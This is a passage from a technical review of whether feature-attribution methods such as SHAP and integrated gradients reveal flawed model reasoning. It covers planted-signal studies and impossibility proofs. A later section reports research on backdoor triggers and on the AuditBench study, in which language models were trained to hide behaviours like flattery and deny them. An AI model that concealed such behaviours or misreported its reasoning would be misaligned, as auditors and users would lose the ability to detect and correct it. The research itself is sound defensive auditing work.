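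For an applicant who meets the patient-distance condition, in a model with only those two features, *S* must be empty. The fraction is then 1/2, and the bracket is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. The interaction value is 0.25, the whole SHAP value of distance, so the main effect is zero and distance matters to this model only in combination with patient type. For the model that approves only nearby spouses of in-patients, the same applicant's interaction value would be 0.125 and the main effect 0.25. Interaction values can therefore distinguish rules that have identical bars.

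An auditor would not need to suspect the connection in advance. The 64 inputs form 2,016 pairs, and a program could rank them by their average interaction. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, using methods that work for any model, explaining their predictions for a kidney disease dataset would take almost two days of processor time with ordinary SHAP values and more than three years with interaction values. Their fast algorithm avoids this for decision trees but not for neural networks. Explaining a network with 64 inputs would be a smaller job, since the kidney disease dataset had 333 features.

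The plots can also be hard to read. An applicant must meet all six conditions to receive the benefit, so the effect of distance depends on every other condition as well as on patient type. If an applicant fails three other conditions, changing the distance makes little difference. Dots for the same distance and patient type would therefore be scattered vertically. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that colour-coded dependence plots become hard to interpret when interactions are complex.

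### Calling the pattern wrong

If the auditor had a perfectly clear dependence plot but did not know the rule, a jump at 40 miles would not concern her, because 40 is as plausible a limit as 50. A jump at age 58 would probably not concern her either. A jump at age 45 might, since most people would think that too young for a pensioner. The plot would then have helped her find a distorted condition that the bar did not show, but she would have relied on what she knew about pensions.

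Common knowledge could even mislead her about the patient-distance condition. In-patients' spouses who live far away do not qualify for the benefit. If she expected a travel benefit to favour people who live far away, she might well object to the network that had learned the correct rule and prefer one that had learned the reverse.

The auditor could spot some faults from the shape of the curve without knowing where the threshold should be. Eligibility rules usually have sharp limits, so a gradual rise suggests that a network has learned a threshold badly. Steging and colleagues describe the distance curve from Bench-Capon's retrained network as too gradual. But the auditor still has to know that the output should follow a sharp rule, because in other fields, such as medicine, a gradual rise in risk would often be correct.

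Lundberg and colleagues used this kind of outside knowledge, in their case medical, to judge whether the model behavior shown in their plots made sense. In their mortality model, the difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60, which they considered plausible because deaths from heart disease rise among men at around that age. When a dependence plot showed the risk starting to climb at a certain blood pressure, they compared that point with the turning point already established in medicine.

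The same paper describes another use of SHAP that needs less knowledge from the user. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain the model's error instead of its output. This requires the correct answer for each case. They simulated the deployment of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and partway through they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The problem was not visible in the overall error, but a plot of how much the room 6 feature contributed to the error clearly showed when the swap happened. Someone who knew nothing about operating rooms could have seen from the plot that something had changed.

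Here the recorded answers provide information about the correct rule, which Chen and colleagues argue the model alone cannot provide. For the benefit networks, the result would depend on which recorded cases the auditor had. Type B cases would contain many more errors to explain than ordinary type A cases, which would contain very few because few of them depend on the patient-distance condition alone.

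### How far the results extend

The calculations hold for a model of any size that follows such a rule. The experimental results are narrower, since they come from one fictional benefit and Rijsbosch's childcare benefit, which has a similar design and also uses artificial data. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the smallest had 12 hidden nodes. Rijsbosch tried networks with more nodes per layer on the welfare benefit, but after training on 2,400 type A cases they reached only about 80 percent accuracy on type B tests.

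How often auditors will face this situation depends on the data. Steging and colleagues consider type A data more realistic because its designer controls less of it. But in their replication, they write that a refused claim typically fails only one condition, as in type B data. If real data follow that pattern, a network with enough data would probably learn the patient-distance condition, leaving fewer flaws in its reasoning for SHAP to miss.

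Many later benchmarks with known rules test only whether attributions are faithful to the model, so they don't settle whether attributions reveal flawed reasoning. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they knew how each one worked. Some networks change the weight of one feature according to the value of another, and others follow logical rules. Because each network performs its task perfectly, the tests can show that an attribution method misrepresents a model, but not whether a faithful attribution would expose a model that had learned the wrong rule. Lee and colleagues also specify correct scores for simple "and" and "or" rules but not for logical formulas in general, so an either-or rule may have no agreed correct attribution to test against.

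Steging and colleagues, like Rijsbosch, read the plots themselves rather than recruiting participants. They knew the rule and the networks' scores on the dedicated tests, and they judged by eye which bars counted as high. Their prior knowledge matters little for the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, because a reader without the rule would have had even less reason to doubt it. It matters more for the network whose flaw SHAP exposed, because nobody checked whether a person who had never seen the six conditions would notice that patient type was missing.

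## Blinded tests with planted spurious signals, 2020–2022

Researchers who plant a flaw in a network can check whether an attribution shows it, but their job is easier than an auditor's because they know what to look for. Researchers had this advantage in tests published in 2020. A larger study in 2022 examined what happens when the person reading the explanation does not know which signal to suspect.

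### Birds against the sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on several kinds of fault. To plant a spurious signal, they put every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97 percent accurate on pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds.

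Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background, using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. LIME scored 0.59, KernelSHAP 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. With a more lenient ideal map, based partly on the network's own attributions for the background, every method scored at least 0.78. They concluded that the methods can identify this fault. But they compared these scores with that of random noise, which was almost zero. A network that ignored the background would have been a harder and more useful comparison.

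They also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's answers and attribution maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for customers from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One classifier had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table gives the mean ratings.

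| Attribution method | Normal classifier | Classifier trained on linked backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The testers clearly preferred the normal classifier when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the flawed one slightly higher when shown integrated gradients maps. For all three methods, most testers said the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. The testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong.

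The study had no group that rated classifiers without seeing the maps, so it doesn't show how much the maps contributed. A tester might have become suspicious just from seeing beagles in canyons. The testers also knew what dogs look like, and the researchers left open whether people would judge the same way on a task they knew nothing about.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used three signals: the text tag "MGH" (as a hospital might print it on an X-ray), a distinctive striped pattern, and a blur applied to the background of the image. They added a signal to the training images of only one class, for example to all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

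They trained networks for three tasks. One sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and the third told ten breeds of dog apart. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they calculated its spurious score:

P[g(x with the signal) = j, given that g(x) ≠ j].

Here *j* is the class that the signal indicated in training, and *x* is an image without the signal. The score is the probability that adding the signal to *x* changes the network's answer from another class to *j*. If adding the tag to 1,000 X-rays that a network had not classified as pre-puberty made it classify 900 of them as pre-puberty, its score would be 0.9.

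They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. These cutoffs clearly separate the two groups, but they exclude networks that rely on a signal only moderately, which would probably be harder to detect.

The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The team chose them because they had done best in the 2020 tests, so the 2022 experiments don't include LIME or SHAP. The researchers compared maps by SSIM in three ways:

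- The **known-signal measure** compares the spurious network's map for an image containing the signal with a correct map, which highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the maps of a spurious and a normal network for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a reader to the flaw.
- The **false-alarm measure** compares the maps of the two networks for an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal network looks as suspicious as the spurious one. A variant compares the normal network's map with the map that would be correct for the spurious network.

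The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the correct map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By this standard, all four methods showed the tag reasonably well when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. The clearest example is the dog-breed task, where the gradient map of a normal network matched the "only the tag matters" map at 0.76, slightly better than the map of a network that relied on the tag, at 0.71. The watermark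 experiments of 2026 found the same problem with a different design.

The blur was much harder to show. Across the three tasks, the known-signal measure was between 0.13 and 0.35, so even someone who suspected the blur would have found little support in the maps. (An appendix table gives much higher values for the blur in the bone-age task, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that the paper doesn't define. This makes the result for the blur less secure than the result for the tag.)

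The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. The researchers took them as evidence that the methods don't help users detect an unknown tag. That fits guided backpropagation, which produced very similar maps for the spurious and normal networks. For the other three methods, the values ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 across the tasks, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a difference is a warning only if it is larger than the usual difference between two normal networks, which the published tables don't report. An auditor with a single network would also have no second map to compare.

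### Images without the signal

As the sheep example showed, a map cannot highlight a patch that the image does not contain. The rest of the map can look sound too. Suppose that a network's output is

g(x) = h(x) + w × t(x),

where *h* reads the bones properly, *t(x)* is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is not, and *w* is the weight of the tag. For an image without the tag, the last term is zero. If integrated gradients starts from a black image, which has no tag either, the term stays at zero along the whole path. The map is then exactly the map of *h*, a sound network. However well the reader knows bones, this map contains no flaw to find.

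A real network may also have stopped using the bones, which could affect its maps of untagged images. But the planted tag identified only one of the five stages of development. The network still had to learn from the hand to tell the other four apart, so its maps for most images could look normal.

SHAP can behave differently because its background distribution may include cases with the signal. If a fifth of the background cases have the tag and *w* is 0.5, an untagged case gets a SHAP value of 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1 for the tag. A reader might notice this value beside the feature's name in a table, but a heat map would show it as a coloured patch in an empty corner of the picture.

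An auditor who looks at enough images will usually come across a common signal. If a fifth of the pictures in a class carry a tag, as with the horses, ten random pictures from that class will include no tagged picture about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If only one picture in a hundred has the tag, a sample of 100 will contain no tagged picture about 37 percent of the time. The auditor also has to compute the attribution for the right class, which Adebayo and colleagues advise should be the one the signal indicates. An auditor who receives only a finished network and a small, clean test set may never see the signal.

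### The study with 200 participants

To find out how people use explanations, the researchers recruited 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model, while 52 reported no familiarity with the field. They told one randomly assigned group about possible spurious signals but did not tell the other. Both groups rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, using the same five-point scale.

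Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly the network's score for a class responds to a concept. The user chooses the concept, such as "hospital tag" or "floppy ears", and supplies example images. A third type of explanation ranked the training images by their influence on the network's answer. A control condition showed only the network's answers.

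The table gives the median ratings. A dagger marks the conditions that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Training-image ranking | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without an explanation, uninformed participants gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4, so they were inclined to deploy it. SmoothGrad and the other two explanations each lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale, so these participants hesitated but did not reject the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the signal. That is correct if "effective" means leading people to reject a flawed model, but the explanations did make participants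 less inclined to deploy it.

Part of that difference may be general caution. The ranking of training images also lowered the normal classifier's median from 4 to 3, so it made people more doubtful without helping them tell the classifiers apart. SmoothGrad left the normal classifier's median at 4, which is more encouraging. However, the paper also marks that condition as significant, and equal medians don't show which way the average moved.

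Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV results rejected the spurious classifier, with a median of 2. A likely reason is that TCAV scores named concepts, so someone who has heard about a tag can look up its score. SmoothGrad's median of 3 was below the control group's 4, but the paper does not mark the difference as significant. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the informed control group even rated the spurious classifier higher than the normal one.

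Participants in the uninformed group were not told about the signal, but they had enough common knowledge about dogs to see that a printed tag has nothing to do with a breed. Most still did not reject the classifier. Someone judging an unfamiliar benefit rule would have less knowledge to draw on.

### What an algorithm can find in a heat map

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than the earlier measures suggest. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier that decides whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, and 50 percent is no better than guessing.

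The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from each type of network, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D(spurious explanations, normal explanations),

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. If the two kinds of explanation have the same distribution, *D* is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, *D* is 1 and it can always be right. In practice the classifiers were not good enough to estimate *D* reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

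The signals were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each type and tested it on the other 30 of each, using new images. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, when the explanations were integrated-gradients maps. "Unrelated images" lack the signal and belong to classes that the signal did not indicate.

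| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

On the 3dshapes images, one heat map was nearly always enough, even when the image was unrelated to the signal. This contradicts the simple model above, in which flawed and sound networks produce the same map for an untagged image. Learning the shortcut must have changed how the flawed networks processed other images too.

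Cardozo and colleagues also questioned the use of SSIM. They invented an ideal explanation method and one that produced pure noise. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal heat maps and 0.965 for the noise, while their own score was 82 percent for the ideal maps and 51 percent for the noise. This looks inconsistent with the 2020 and 2022 studies, in which random images had a similarity close to zero. The formula for SSIM suggests an explanation. Within a small window of images *a* and *b*, with means *m*, variances *v* and covariance cov, it is

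[2m(a)m(b) + c₁] × [2cov(a, b) + c₂] / ([m(a)² + m(b)² + c₁] × [v(a) + v(b) + c₂]).

The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. If the values in both maps are small compared with these constants, SSIM is close to 1 whatever the maps show. SSIM values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers scaled their maps in the same way.

A person might not match this high accuracy. The researchers write that the 3dshapes heat maps show no obvious sign that a human could use, though they did not test this with participants. Nobody pointed out the signal in the image, but the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, all involving the same signal that it later had to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have such labelled examples.

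This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument that an explanation computed from the model alone cannot show that the model is mistaken. Here the outside knowledge came from the labels. An auditor who suspected that a network relied on a corner square could train 200 networks to build such a detector, but pasting the square onto some test images and counting how many answers change would be far easier.

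### Planted words in text

Heat maps over text have an advantage over heat maps of images because readers can recognise the meaning of each highlighted word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether attributions rank planted words at the top. They enlarged three text datasets by 20 percent, adding examples in which invented words determined the label. In the simplest version, "#0" or "#1" alone determined the label. In another, these words did so only if another special word was also present. In the last, both "#0" and "#1" appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

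Networks trained on the data with planted words scored at least 99.7 percent on texts where only those words predicted the label, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 percent. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer would not have noticed the shortcut from those results.

When the shortcut was one word, Bastings and colleagues checked whether that word ranked first. When it was two words, they measured the share of the top two words that belonged to the shortcut. The table shows the results for long film reviews, in percent, using one of the better settings of each method. BERT is a language model from 2018, and an LSTM is an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

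| Network and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 66 | 80 |
| BERT, gradient | 99 | 87 | 96 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 99 | 62 | 61 |
| BERT, LIME | 99 | 77 | 71 |

Every method found the single word, but most had trouble with pairs. A result near 50 percent can mean that a method ranks one word at the top and the other far down. For the LSTM and the context shortcut in a collection of Wikipedia comments, a reader of the gradient scores would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. Sentiment classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", and highlighting only the "3" would not reveal that.

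Small technical choices also affected the results. With BERT and the single word, integrated gradients fell from 99 to 59 percent when the baseline was a zero vector instead of BERT's marker for a hidden word. Bastings and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant the type of shortcut they suspect and choose the method that finds it. This advice is sensible, but developers can follow it only if they already suspect a type of shortcut. The tests also had no human readers, and "#0" is much stranger than most words in a real shortcut.

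Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural signal with the language model GPT-2. In about 0.3 percent of the training data, they inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. The model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when those reviews contained the name planted in negative ones.

They compared this name's scores with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It finds the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, whose output most favours one label. It then scores each word by multiplying how much attention those heads give it by how strongly the information they take from it favours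 a label. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that much of the shortcut depended on them.

This comparison shows that attributions can distinguish a shortcut from a harmless word of the same kind. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew to compare names. A reader who saw one actor's name highlighted might think that good actors make good films, and participants in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) invented similar explanations for highlighted words.

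### Later tests with hidden triggers and behaviours

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. A smiley sticker, for example, made it classify almost any picture as a bullfrog. They tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a sticker, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector. Casper and colleagues add that this was a generous test, since an auditor would not normally have pictures with the trigger.

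Language models can also describe their reasoning in words, but these descriptions are no more reliable for finding planted signals. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a planted hint in only 20.7 percent of trials, although they nearly always confirmed having seen it when asked afterwards.

The closest recent counterpart to the blinded study uses an AI agent instead of human participants. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. The agent had to identify the behaviour without knowing the list. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 percent with a tool that generated many different text openings for the model to complete.

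None of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues tested was a feature attribution, but their results show that useful evidence does not always lead to discovery. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers checked the output separately, yet did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

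## Mathematical limits on what attributions can show

The tests with planted signals covered only particular networks and attribution methods, so a better method might still have done well. A proof can rule this out for a whole class of methods, even when their scores are exact. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and some of these leave an auditor with more options than the word "impossibility" implies.

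### One score for different behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for a case always sum to the model's output for that case minus its average output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

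Suppose a user sees the scores for one case and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little. She has two descriptions of the response to choose between, such as "stays flat" and "rises". Her specificity is her chance of correctly choosing the first description, and her sensitivity is her chance of correctly choosing the second, each taken for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that, however she interprets the scores,

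specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores guarantee her nothing better than a guess.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that some of the background lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either response near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

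A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the feature be distance from the hospital, with background values spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles. An applicant lives 20 miles away and the model's output for her is 0.5. Between 10 and 30 miles, the output might stay at 0.5, rise steadily from 0 to 1, or fall steadily from 1 to 0. In all three versions it averages 0.5 over this stretch, which is a fifth of the range. If *c* is the average output over the rest of the range, completeness fixes her score at

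0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × c) = 0.4 − 0.8c.

The score depends only on what the model does for people who live elsewhere. If *c* is 0.5, all three versions score 0, although two of them respond strongly to distance near her home. If *c* is 0, all three score 0.4, although one of them doesn't respond to distance there at all. Bilodeau and colleagues show that when models have more features, any local behaviour can occur with any score.

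The same applies to spurious signals when the question is whether slightly changing a watermark's pixels changes the output. A feature with a score of zero can also still affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria did not affect the measured benefit of treatment.

This is a limit on faithfulness, so knowing the correct rule does not remove it. Even if the user knows that the output should stay flat between 10 and 30 miles, she can't tell from her applicant's score whether it does.

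The theorem requires success on every possible model, however, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range affected the output unusually strongly, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, though, so they are a poor model of someone looking for a whole tag.

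Users can also compare scores across cases. In the distance example, the score rises by 1 between 10 and 30 miles if the output rises from 0 to 1, and stays constant if the output is flat. A dependence plot would therefore distinguish versions that a single score cannot. The theorem covers only scores for one case and small changes in features that take many values. It does not address whether removing a tag altogether would change the answer.

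### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To test whether a feature matters near its present value, the user can try *n* random values in that neighbourhood and flag the feature if the output changes by more than a chosen amount. This never flags a feature to which the model does not respond. If the output cannot change faster than *L* times the input, and the user wants to catch a change of at least ε within a distance δ, the chance of success is

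1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90 percent.

Pasting a suspected tag onto some images, as in the horse study, takes far less work, but someone who doesn't already suspect a particular feature cannot test every group of pixels.

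### Boolean counterexamples to Shapley values

The impossibility theorem does not cover features with only two values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found problems there too, using functions small enough to check completely. One of them is

(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃).

This could be a rule about paperwork for the hospital-visit benefit. The applicant needs a letter from the ward (x₂) if the spouse is an in-patient (x₁ = 1), or an appointment letter (x₃) if the spouse is an out-patient (x₁ = 0).

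Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance through sets of features that guarantee an output. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

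For example, the model refuses an applicant whose spouse is an in-patient and who has an appointment letter but no ward letter. Patient type and the missing ward letter together guarantee the refusal, but neither does alone. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so the appointment letter is irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, suppose all eight feature combinations are equally common. The table gives the model's average output when only some of this applicant's details are known.

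| Known details | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.5 |
| Ward letter | 0.25 |
| Appointment letter | 0.75 |
| Patient type, ward letter | 0 |
| Patient type, appointment letter | 0.5 |
| Ward letter, appointment letter | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 |

The three details can arrive in six orders. The appointment letter comes first in two of them and raises the average by 0.25. In one order it comes after the ward letter alone and again adds 0.25. In the other three orders it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

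(2 × 0.25 + 0.25) / 6 = 0.125.

Patient type scores −0.25 and the ward letter −0.375. The three scores sum to −0.5, as they should, but the irrelevant ward letter has a nonzero score.

If the applicant has both letters, the model approves her. Patient type and the ward letter are together sufficient for approval, and so are the two letters. All three features are therefore relevant, yet patient type scores zero. Learning patient type when only the ward letter is known raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it when only the appointment letter is known lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5. These effects cancel, and in the other four orders learning patient type has no effect.

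*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. One construction takes any function, adds a second copy with separate inputs, and adds a switch that, like patient type, selects between the copies. If both copies receive the same values and return 1, the switch scores zero even though it is relevant.

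Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common the problems are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature had a nonzero score for at least one input in 99.67 percent of the functions, and a relevant feature scored zero in 11.90 percent. The most misleading outcome, an irrelevant feature with the largest score, occurred for only 1,664 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 0.16 percent. Every function counts equally in these figures, so they don't give the rate for trained models.

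Marques-Silva and Huang call Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Whether that is fair depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. Camburu and colleagues had argued earlier that Shapley values average over many altered versions of a case, while minimal sufficient sets concern the case as it stands, and they regard both as legitimate and leave the choice to the user. The appointment letter does influence the model, since it decides the outcome for the spouses of out-patients, so its score doesn't break the guarantee that a feature with no influence scores zero. A feature that influences the model can also score zero.

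The examples show that a longer bar in the plots does not necessarily mean that a feature mattered more to a particular decision, although the plots are commonly read that way. Knowing the correct rule would not help here either. An auditor who knew that patient type should matter would see its score of zero and might report a missing condition in a model that applies the rule perfectly.

### Corrected SHAP scores

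Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review the argument so far and extend it beyond yes-or-no outputs. One of their examples has two binary features. The output is 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known and 1.25 with x₂ known, so x₁ scores

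½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0,

while the irrelevant x₂ scores 0.25. They also construct a continuous model with the same fault, which shows that sudden jumps in the output are not to blame.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's way of sharing credit but gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature example, x₁ then scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the refused applicant, patient type and the ward letter score one half each, and the appointment letter scores 0. For the approved applicant with both letters, the ward letter scores two thirds and the other two features one sixth each. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

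The corrected scores would help an auditor see which facts settled a decision, but they make some flaws harder to detect. Létoffé and colleagues require that the scores stay the same when someone renames the outputs. A model that gets every approval decision wrong therefore has the same corrected scores as a perfect model in every case, whereas the two models' ordinary SHAP values would have opposite signs. The correction also doesn't separate the four patient-distance rules that had identical SHAP summary bars, because the average corrected score for distance is 0.5 under each of them.

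The scores are also hard to compute, because proving that a set is sufficient requires checking every possible input. For complex models, a program called nuSHAP checks only a sample and treats a set as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. If the sample lacks the cases in which a feature matters, the feature will look irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few places. Average agreement ranged from below 0.1 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets and was 0 for handwritten digits. They describe the results as showing "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits better than the dataset that scored 0.84. The disagreement alone isn't evidence against SHAP, because the two programs measure different things.

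### What should replace an absent feature?

Lundberg and Lee defined a model's output when a feature's value is unknown as the average output over real cases that share the known values, but they usually approximated it by drawing the missing values from the background data. These are now rival definitions, the first called observational and the second interventional, and most software uses the interventional one. In the Boolean examples, every combination of feature values is equally common, so both definitions give the same scores and switching between them would not solve the problem.

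When features are correlated, the choice between the interventional and observational definitions can determine whether a network appears to use a feature it ignores. Suppose a network uses only the bones in an X-ray to detect a disease, half the patients have the disease, and a hospital tag appears on all of their images and no others. For a diseased patient, the interventional definition gives the bones 0.5 and the tag 0. The observational definition gives each 0.25, because the tag predicts the network's output as well as the bones do. An auditor looking for a shortcut wants to know whether the network uses the tag, so the interventional definition suits her better.

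But the interventional definition can also hide a feature that the model uses. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every case that can occur, even though the model's output for those cases depends on it. For example, suppose that young workers, middle-aged workers, middle-aged retirees and old retirees each make up a quarter of the data, and that a model gives the following outputs.

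| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0.75 | 0 (nobody in the data) |
| Retired | 0 (nobody in the data) | 0.75 | 1 |

For a young worker, the average output is 0.875 with nothing known, 0.5 with only age known, and 0.625 with only employment known. Adding age first lowers the average by 0.375, and adding it second raises it by 0.375, from 0.625 to 1. The SHAP value of age is therefore zero, and the same cancellation happens for the other three groups. The model scores a young worker 0.25 higher than a middle-aged one, but its outputs for people who don't exist mask this difference, so the summary plot would have no bar for age.

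With the observational definition, age scores 0.125 for a young worker and −0.125 for a middle-aged one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a different remedy that keeps the interventional definition. The user shuffles each column separately before calculating the scores, so the cases include young retirees and old workers. In the example, age then gets a bar of about 0.19. They prove that a very short bar on shuffled data justifies discarding a feature, and that this holds for KernelSHAP even if it estimates the true SHAP values poorly.

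This makes it safer to conclude that a model ignores a feature. But long bars become harder to interpret, since a feature might have a long bar only because of people who could never apply.

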